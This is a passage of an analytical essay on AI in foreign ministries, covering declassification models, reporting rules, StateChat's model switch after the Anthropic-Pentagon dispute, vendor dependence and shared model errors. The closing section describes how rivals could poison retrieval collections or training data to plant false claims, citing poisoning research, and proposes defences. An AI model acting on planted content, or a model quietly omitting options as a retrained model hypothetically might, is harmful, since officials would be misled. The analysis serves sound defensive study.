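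That reply addresses leaks but not influence. Seeking the opposite view is sensible, and prime ministers have always tested ideas on friends who hold no office. But journalists can identify a friend, ask about his interests and notice when his views appear in policy. A chatbot's answer may vary with the wording of the question, so without the conversation nobody can judge what kind of second opinion Kristersson received. There are also few forums for holding him to account. According to the Riksdag's *Regeringskansliets utlämnande av handlingar*, a parliamentary question to Kristersson about a different records dispute, Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman can't supervise the government or individual ministers.

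An information request also depends on people admitting that relevant records exist. When someone asked for chatbot transcripts from Scottish ministers' special advisers, the Scottish Government replied in *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* that there were none, citing the advisers' confirmation that they did not use AI for government business. That may well be true, but the published reply gives no other evidence for it.

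### Machine learning and the archive

AI also affects what the public can learn decades later. Classified American records of lasting historical value become public after 25 years unless a reviewer exempts them. The State Department reviews more than 100,000 cables a year and will have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030, according to the American Historical Association. The department began using machine learning for these reviews in 2023.

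In *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997. The model then scored each cable from 1998 between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cables that looked more like those reviewers had kept secret. The team set the model to release cables scoring below 0.10 and withhold those above 0.90, and people reviewed the ones in between.

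On the first run the model released 60 per cent of the cables, withheld 1 per cent and left 39 per cent for people to decide. After reviewers checked a random 2.5 per cent of its decisions and the team retrained it, the undecided share fell to 8 per cent. In the end, the department accepted the model's decision for 80 per cent of the 1998 cables and people decided the rest. Reviewers also checked every decision to withhold, which is the right arrangement for public access because the software could release a cable on its own but not withhold one.

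Accuracy figures for this work can mislead, because the department eventually declassified 98 per cent of the 1998 cables. A program that released everything would have been right 98 per cent of the time on that collection. A senior official, Eric Stein, claimed 97 per cent accuracy for an earlier pilot, according to ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot*. The decisions to withhold are a harder test. In one round of checks, reviewers agreed with only 58.1 per cent of them, when the team had expected 85 per cent. The team concluded that the declassification guidance had been misinterpreted, and resolved the problem by going over the policy with the reviewers. That conclusion may be correct, but the reviewers were supposed to check the model, and an outsider can't tell from the published account whether the reviewers or the model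 had applied the policy correctly.

The model could also release many cables by mistake. Stehle and colleagues put its accuracy at 99 per cent, give or take one point. If it released 80 per cent of a year's 650,000 cables on its own and 1 per cent of those releases were wrong, that would be 5,200 mistakes. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but the team gives no error rate for them. Without the model, a growing number of cables could easily go unread.

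More recent records come out through requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In the 2023 financial year the State Department received 15,713 requests and processed 12,576, so its backlog grew by about 3,100. The department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) describes a tool that matches new requests with similar old ones, so that staff can reuse earlier searches and redactions. Most requesters should get an answer sooner, but if the first search missed a file, everyone who asks a similar question later may get the same incomplete answer. The National Archives suggest keeping the prompts used for record searches in each case file, which would be a partial remedy.

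A cable that an officer drafts with StateChat this year will reach the 25-year review in 2051. By then, a model will probably help decide whether historians can read it, and the prompts used to draft it may no longer exist.

### Rules and what they leave out

The United States requires civilian agencies to publish yearly lists of their AI uses. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, excludes intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a national security system. It also lets agencies report common uses collectively, including writing first drafts of briefings, summarising long reports, searching an agency's files and sorting email. Collective reporting is a reasonable way to avoid thousands of identical entries, but these common uses make up most of what a diplomatic assistant does.

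The stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which an earlier OMB memorandum defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must report each such use separately. Once a use is fully deployed, they must also state whether they have tested the AI, assessed its impact, arranged an independent review and set up an appeal process. Most of these questions are multiple choice, so the public may learn that a review took place but not its findings.

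Each agency decides which of its uses count as high-impact, and the term "principal basis" can be interpreted in different ways. A visa office can say that an officer makes every decision and the score only sets the order of the queue, as the Dutch ministry did. A cable summary affects what a minister believes but doesn't directly decide anyone's rights. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive safeguards for a particular system, with a written reason. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, or at least the number of waivers if the use itself is secret. But chief AI officers are also supposed to promote AI, as Patel notes of those in the national security agencies.

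Federal agencies reported 445 high-impact AI uses in their 2025 lists, according to Government Executive (2026). The State Department's total for all AI uses rose from 31 in 2023 to 51 in 2024, and its generative AI uses from 1 to 18, according to GAO. These totals are a poor measure of influence. A bot that fills in procurement data, the first entry in an archived copy of the State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024), adds as much to the count as a chatbot with tens of thousands of users. Under the State Department's *DOS Compliance Plan with OMB M-24-10* (2024), the chief AI officer checks each entry with the person responsible for the tool, and the department's leaders clear the list before publication. OMB forbids agencies to leave out a use to avoid embarrassment, but an outsider would struggle to detect such an omission.

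The European Union's AI Act treats visas more strictly, classing as high-risk any AI that helps authorities examine visa applications or assess the risk posed by someone who wants to enter. Such systems need logs, human oversight and staff who know about automation bias. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The authorities must also register the systems, but migration entries go into a part of the EU database that the public can't see. The Act might not cover the Dutch screening system at all, because software that only follows rules people wrote does not count as AI. The ministry could argue that its if-then profiles fit that description, even though it derived them from data on past applicants.

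The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a visa system that checks for overstayers as well as terrorists does not qualify. The exclusion makes little difference to diplomatic reporting, because the high-risk list does not include advice to ministers on foreign policy. An assistant that summarises cables would avoid the strictest duties even if nobody claimed the exclusion.

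Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than law. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records by January 2025. Departments can withhold details on grounds such as national security, and the standard may not cover a tool that briefs a minister on another government anyway.

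### Why the state remains responsible

Responsibility is simpler to establish between states. Under the UN International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Its officials' conduct is attributable to it even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Attribution therefore doesn't depend on why an official made a mistake, whether they were misled by an AI model or by a misinformed clerk.

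Suppose a model attributes a cyberattack to the wrong country, and the victim retaliates by suspending a treaty it would otherwise have to honour. International law allows such countermeasures only against a state that has actually done wrong. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. The mistaken government would therefore have broken the law and would owe reparation, however carefully its officials had used the software.

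Some obligations depend on what a state knew or intended. For example, a government that helps another break the law is responsible only if it knew the circumstances. An AI system's logs could then be important evidence, because they might show that a warning reached officials or that it was left out of a summary.

Even when a state is legally responsible, a court must be able to hear the case, and international courts usually need the consent of both sides. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. A ruling against a state also does not identify which official should be held to account at home.

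### What each safeguard would reveal

Most proposals for keeping people accountable combine a few simple mechanisms. Each could expose a particular kind of failure, unless it becomes a formality.

| Safeguard | What it would reveal | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Named sign-off | Who accepted the output | The person has no time or means to check it |
| Decision log | The instructions, model version, answer and later edits | Nobody reads it, or officials switch to a private account |
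| Source links | Whether a cable supports a claim | Nobody opens them, and omissions have no link |
| Preserved dissent | Which objections reached the decision-maker | A model adds a stock objection to every file |
| Independent testing | How often the tool fails on the ministry's own work | A pass for an old version covers every later one |

A ministry can test whether officials check the summaries they approve. It could occasionally add a summary with a known fault to an official's queue and withdraw it before it went further. Airport security services already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. An official who catches half of the planted faults has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing ten in a row (0.5¹⁰), so someone who approves all ten is almost certainly not checking. Before blaming the official, the ministry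 should establish whether a manager is responsible, for example by allowing only two minutes per summary.

Inspectors can use logs in a similar way to check whether staff use the source links. If the assistant records which links a reader opens, an inspector can count how many briefs went to the minister without anyone opening a single cable. Staff could click without reading, but the count would at least identify the offices where nobody opens the links. Inspectors should also review cases at random, because logs do little to prevent scandals if people consult them only afterwards.

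A recorded objection may help a body that later reviews a decision more than it helps the decision itself. Stuart Wilson's note on the lack of evidence did not stop Rümeysa Öztürk's visa from being revoked, but it stayed on record, and the judge could use it. A ministry should therefore keep a person's objection in their own words and under their name, separate from any counterarguments that a model writes on request.

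Independent test results soon go out of date. Those for StateChat's first model, for example, do not describe its replacement. Pozniak and Sania propose testing by task, which makes it practical to repeat the important tests whenever the model or its standing instructions change. The tester's independence also adds little if the office that bought the tool chooses the questions.

The CRAFT principles, set out in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), are meant to combine several of these safeguards for policymakers in general. The letters stand for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under the principles, officials should choose their tools deliberately and stay able to work without them, check outputs against original sources, name a person who answers for each decision, look for groups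 and views that the model has left out, and disclose how they used it. Fourie and colleagues argue that a named person can answer for the work only if control and rigour are already in place. An official who signs for an output without being able to check it can't explain it.

If an office applied the principles seriously, it would be clear whether it could still do its work without the model and who had checked what. But the principles include no test, penalty or outside inspector, so an office could reduce them to a five-item checklist on a cover sheet. Fourie and colleagues report no trial of them.

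Fourie and colleagues say officials should disclose more as the model's role moves from improving a text's language to contributing to its substance. This rule is also hard to apply, because in a diplomatic report an edit from "may split" to "likely to split" looks like a change of wording but makes the prediction stronger. They follow their own rule by disclosing that a language model helped them to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the document, drafted a table and assisted with the final edit. They say they verified every claim and source. Readers learn a good deal from this, but not which model they used or which sources it failed to find.

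## Who gains and loses power

A foreign ministry that adopts an AI assistant has to decide who may search its files, which company supplies the model and where the model runs. These decisions can shift power between headquarters and embassies, between the government and its suppliers, and between states.

### Headquarters and the embassies

Suppose an official in Washington wants to know what five governments think of a sanctions proposal. She would ask five desk officers, who each decide what to pass on and can add a warning or an argument. If she can instead ask an AI assistant that searches diplomatic cables, the desk officers may never learn that she asked, and they lose influence even if the answer is accurate.

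The same search can help a junior officer at a small embassy. She can find out what neighbouring posts have reported about a minister she is due to meet, which once required help from a well-connected colleague in Washington. If what she learns in the meeting contradicts those reports, she can say so in her next cable.

Research on companies suggests that both effects are real. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano and colleagues studied nearly a thousand manufacturers in the United States and Europe. Plant managers tended to have more autonomy where software gave them better information, and less where networks made it easier to communicate with head office. Cable search both provides information and makes communication easier, so these results do not predict which effect will be stronger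 in a foreign ministry.

The evidence from StateChat is mostly about capacity. FedScoop reports that missions have begun designing their own tools on the platform, and that use at an embassy rises by "orders of magnitude" after a training visit. The State Department counts more than 120 projects staff have built on it, including crisis-management tools. Users also have some say over the product. For one six-month plan, the developers drew on about 800 survey responses and 22 interviews with heavy users, and users voted on a shortlist of improvements.

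But a team in Washington runs the platform, sets the rules for building on it and draws up that shortlist. Kelly Fletcher, the chief information officer, could describe the effect of training because her staff can see how much each embassy uses the tool. Her colleague Amy Ritualo also wants to monitor what future AI agents decide and why, according to FedScoop. This monitoring would help catch errors and show headquarters much more of how officers abroad work.

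Recent staffing changes don't settle the question. In July 2025 the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees, all in domestic jobs, saying it was removing duplicate offices and non-core functions. That December it recalled nearly thirty career ambassadors. The dismissals cut headquarters staff, and the recalls weakened embassies. Both came after StateChat's launch, but the timing isn't evidence that software caused either.

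Access can also change for reasons unrelated to software. After some 250,000 American cables leaked in 2010, the State Department disconnected its cable database from the classified network that the armed forces used to read it, which cut off military readers. Who gains from cable search will likewise depend on whether embassy staff are allowed to search as widely as officials in Washington.

The department could measure influence directly by introducing cable search at embassies in random order. It could then count how often ministerial briefs cite cables from the embassies that have it, how often Washington asks those embassies for their views, and how often their objections reach the final memo. Usage figures alone can't show whether an embassy has gained influence or is just writing more reports that nobody reads.

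### How StateChat lost Claude

In early 2026 StateChat ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the whole government, had announced an agreement that offered Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025).

The State Department lost the model because of a dispute it had no part in. Anthropic also had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, the company said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon's position, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules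 Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, was that a private vendor should not dictate how the military uses a tool it has bought.

On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The order also covered agencies that were not involved in the dispute. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), a NASA laboratory had announced a month earlier that Claude had helped plan a drive on Mars.

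The State Department acted within days. *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) quotes a memo seen by Reuters: "For now, StateChat will use GPT4.1 from OpenAI." Nextgov/FCW obtained an internal document that confirmed the change and gave staff until 6 March to move any custom chatbots they had built on Claude. A department spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the department was following the President's direction to cancel Anthropic contracts, and did not claim that GPT-4.1 was better.

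According to the document, the replacement's data ended in May 2024, while an unnamed source told Nextgov/FCW that the Claude version had data from June 2025. StateChat therefore lost about 13 months of general knowledge, including the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024 and the American tariffs of April 2025. If an officer asked about Syria, retrieval could supply newer cables, but where those cables left something out, the model might still answer as if Assad were president.

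Nobody has published a comparison of the two models on diplomatic work, so the effect of the switch on StateChat's summaries is unknown. The department's survey on time savings came before the switch, so it can't show whether the savings have changed.

### What the courts decided, and which model runs now

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Rita Lin, the federal judge in California hearing the first, temporarily blocked the President's order. Her ruling bound the State Department, among other agencies, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. GSA put Claude back on its purchasing lists. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that workers who had lost the government version were hearing that they could use it again. The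 government told the court in a status report on 6 April, summarised by Mondaq, that it had restored access to Anthropic's products.

None of this required the State Department to put Claude back into StateChat. The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, when any agency could lawfully choose another supplier.

Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August, calling the Pentagon's designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished the company for its public statements, and that the Pentagon's risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding of how the technology works.

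Anthropic lost the second lawsuit, which concerned a different statute, by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, whereas the one in Lin's case requires the risk to come from an adversary. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal, while the Pentagon's spokesman said the ruling "completely validates" its position, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, but the decision does not bar the rest of the government from using them.

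The last model publicly confirmed in StateChat was GPT-4.1, in March. The department may well have replaced it since, because the memo said "for now" and newer models are available. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported in August that agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but that doesn't establish that StateChat uses them. A member of Congress who wanted to know which model summarises American cables would have to ask the department.

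### Who depends on whom

The government had more power over Anthropic in this dispute than the usual warnings about vendor dependence suggest. The State Department replaced Anthropic's model in StateChat within days, partly because it had built its platform as a shared service for many tools. It now recommends this approach to other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026).

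The State Department's direct spending gave Anthropic little reason to compromise. Harris and Cho found one award from the department to the company in 2026, for $18,960, though the department may also have paid for Claude through other contractors. In February Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, or about $18,960 every 43 seconds. By May the annual rate had passed $47 billion, so the ban did not stop the company's growth. Some defence contractors did drop Claude, however, and Anthropic told the court the damage was irreparable.

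The department also depended on Anthropic because its staff had written instructions and built tools around Claude. An instruction that makes one model keep a caveat may not work on another, so a ministry can switch models quickly and with little work only if it doesn't retest its tools.

A developer can also change what a model will do. Two of the three appeal judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would stop Claude from performing tasks the military considered authorised. A foreign ministry could face a milder form of this problem if a developer retrained the model it uses to avoid discussing threats or covert action. Officials would see a refusal, but they might not notice if the model began leaving such options off a list. There is no public evidence that any supplier has done this to a foreign ministry.

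Price may matter more in future. When the $1 offer for ChatGPT ended in September 2026, a new agreement replaced it with half-price charges for actual use until the end of 2028, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Suppliers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. Suppose StateChat's 62,000 users each ask ten questions a week, each question uses 8,000 tokens, and the full price is $3 per million tokens (the last three figures are invented). The discounted bill is

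62,000 × 10 × 52 × 8,000 × $1.50 / 1,000,000 ≈ $387,000 a year.

That is small compared with the $18.2 million invested in the department's AI. But an agent that reads dozens of documents for each task could use a hundred times as many tokens, raising the bill to about $39 million. By then the department might have reorganized its work around agents. The agreement does not commit agencies to any spending, so they can leave, but their staff would have to go back to doing the work themselves or learn another system.

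One remedy is to offer several models. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, with the stated aim of "eliminating vendor lock". Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one raises its prices or withdraws a model, but a foreign government that rents the same three models would still depend entirely on American companies.

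### Can a small delegation keep up?

Small states have long been at a disadvantage in large negotiations because they have few people to read drafts and prepare positions. Diana Panke's *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013), on the UN General Assembly, found that smaller states tend to be less active, though some compensate by concentrating on a few issues. A language model could help with this work. A delegation of three could use one to compare forty pages of amendments, find earlier wording in old treaties and draft a reply overnight.

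The delegation would still have only three people, so if six working groups met at the same time, it could prepare for all of them but attend only three. It also couldn't meet informally with thirty other delegations, and Camp David suggests that a negotiator may learn a lot in private.

Some countries also have far more private records than others. At the American rate of about 23 cables a day per post, a country with 20 posts would produce about 470 a day, while the United States produces about 6,300. If both countries buy the same search tool, the United States can search more than 13 times as many new reports each day. AI should therefore narrow the gap between countries most where the documents are public, such as UN drafts and voting records. Where a country's advantage comes from its own ministry's reporting, the same tool could widen the gap.

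Costs also depend on language. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A ministry that pays by the token would pay more to process cables in a language that needs more tokens, and could fit fewer of them into a single request. Newer models have reduced some of these gaps, but models still tend to work best in languages with plenty of training text.

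Singapore is the best example for the argument that AI can help small states gain power, since its foreign minister built a useful assistant on a very cheap computer. But Singapore is also rich and has many engineers, and the assistant still depends on Claude. Nobody has measured whether the tool has improved Singapore's results in any negotiation.

A decision in another country can end access to the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The restrictions ended on 30 June, but Newsday reports that Mythos 5 came back only for organisations in the United States that the government had approved. A foreign ministry that had moved its work to Fable 5 on its release would have lost it three days later.

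At the same time, the United States is helping its partners to buy American AI. *State Department Launches AI Export 'Concierge' Pilot for Pax Silica Partners* (Edwards, 2026) describes a service that uses the State Department's diplomatic posts to help members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, obtain software, hardware and power equipment. Singapore is a member. For a small state, this may be the quickest way to get tools it could not build, but it also makes the state more vulnerable to the next American restriction.

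### Renting, hosting and building

A ministry can reduce this vulnerability by running more of the system itself, though one that owns its platform may still rent the model inside it.

| Arrangement | Example | Who could withdraw it | What the ministry needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model, own small system | Singapore's minister's assistant | The developer or the US government | Little money, some skill |
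| Rented model, own secure platform | StateChat | The developer or the US government | Engineers, security staff, a large budget |
| Open model on own servers | A ministry running Apertus | No outsider, once the ministry has a copy | Chips, engineers, its own tests |
| Own rules and data | The Dutch visa profiles | The Dutch government or a court | Past cases and analysts |

Apertus is an open language model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, and anyone can download it. It was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Even a small foreign ministry could afford two such chips, though a ministry with many users would need more.

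The staff would be harder to find. StateChat's team includes engineers, security analysts, testers and trainers, and it took about a year to get permission to handle sensitive material. A small ministry with two capable engineers would depend on them instead of on a company, and they might leave. Open models also usually perform worse than the best commercial ones, and a downloaded model still has any national leanings it acquired in training.

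Hosting does have an advantage for accountability, because the ministry can keep the exact model for as long as an inquiry might need it.

A state without suitable chips at home may have to rely on foreigners even to host its own AI system. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) that only about thirty countries had public cloud facilities with the specialised chips that AI uses. A ministry elsewhere would have to import chips for its own building or put its diplomatic cables on servers abroad. Neighbouring states could share a secure data centre, but they would have to trust one another with their cables.

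### When allies share a model

If several allies rent the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose three governments want to know whether a certain state carried out a cyberattack. Each initially puts the chance that it did at 50 per cent, and each government's assessment is right 90 per cent of the time. All three conclude that the state was responsible.

If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are

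(0.9 / 0.1)³ = 729 to 1,

or a probability of 99.9 per cent. Now suppose that all three gave the same evidence to the same model and adopted its answer. The three assessments amount to one, the odds are 9 to 1, and the probability is 90 per cent. Leaders who mistake the second situation for the first will think they have about one chance in 730 of accusing an innocent government, when they have one in ten.

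Governments have made this kind of mistake without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi informant known as "Curveball" invented claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories and passed them to German intelligence. His claims reached both American and British assessments, which then seemed to support each other.

Using models from different companies may protect allies from shared errors less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on four-choice questions, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study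 used test questions rather than intelligence assessments, and no public case shows allies making the same error because they shared a model.

A shared model can still be the better choice for each government alone. A government that is right 90 per cent of the time would cut its error rate from 10 to 4 per cent by relying on a model that is right 96 per cent of the time. But if three such governments judged independently and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Allies could keep most of the benefits of both the model and independent judgement if at least one of them had its analysts reach a conclusion before consulting the model, and if they compared sources as well as conclusions.

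### When a rival plants the evidence

A rival that knows a ministry uses AI can try to influence what the model reads. In the simplest case, it publishes a false report on websites that the ministry's software collects from, and the software indexes it along with genuine reports. When an officer asks about the subject, the software retrieves the false report because it closely matches the question, and the model includes the claim in a summary. If the officer repeats the claim in a cable, it enters the ministry's own files. The next search may present it as the embassy's reporting, with no sign that it came from a rival.

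Laboratory evidence shows that the retrieval step is vulnerable. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues found that planting a handful of texts in a collection of millions was usually enough to make a system give the answer an attacker wanted. Their attacker could add texts to the collection directly. StateChat works in a closed environment and its cables come from American staff, so a rival would first have to deceive an officer or a contact, as rivals have long done. Assistants that search the open web are more exposed.

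Studies disagree about how often chatbots repeat disinformation from the open web. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots with different questions and found disinformation in only about 5 per cent of answers. They argue that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources on a subject are scarce, and that this can happen without deliberate manipulation. NewsGuard chose questions about claims the network had already spread, which may explain part of the difference. Diplomats might encounter disinformation in more than 5 per cent of answers, because they often ask about places that few reliable journalists cover.

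A rival could also plant text in the data from which a developer trains its next model. The model may then learn the planted claim, which a ministry can't remove by deleting a document. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents needed to create a hidden fault hardly grew with the size of the model. In their main experiment, the fault was only that a particular phrase made the model produce gibberish. It remains conjecture that a rival could use this method to give a leading commercial model a lasting false belief about, say, a border dispute.

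Ministries can defend the retrieval route more easily than the training route because they control the files. They can keep web material apart from cables and label every claim with its first source, so that a line from an unknown website is still marked as such after an officer copies it into a cable. They can also require a second, independent source before a claim reaches the minister. A ministry has no document to label when a model learned the claim in training. If its allies rent the same model, they may only repeat the claim when asked to confirm it.
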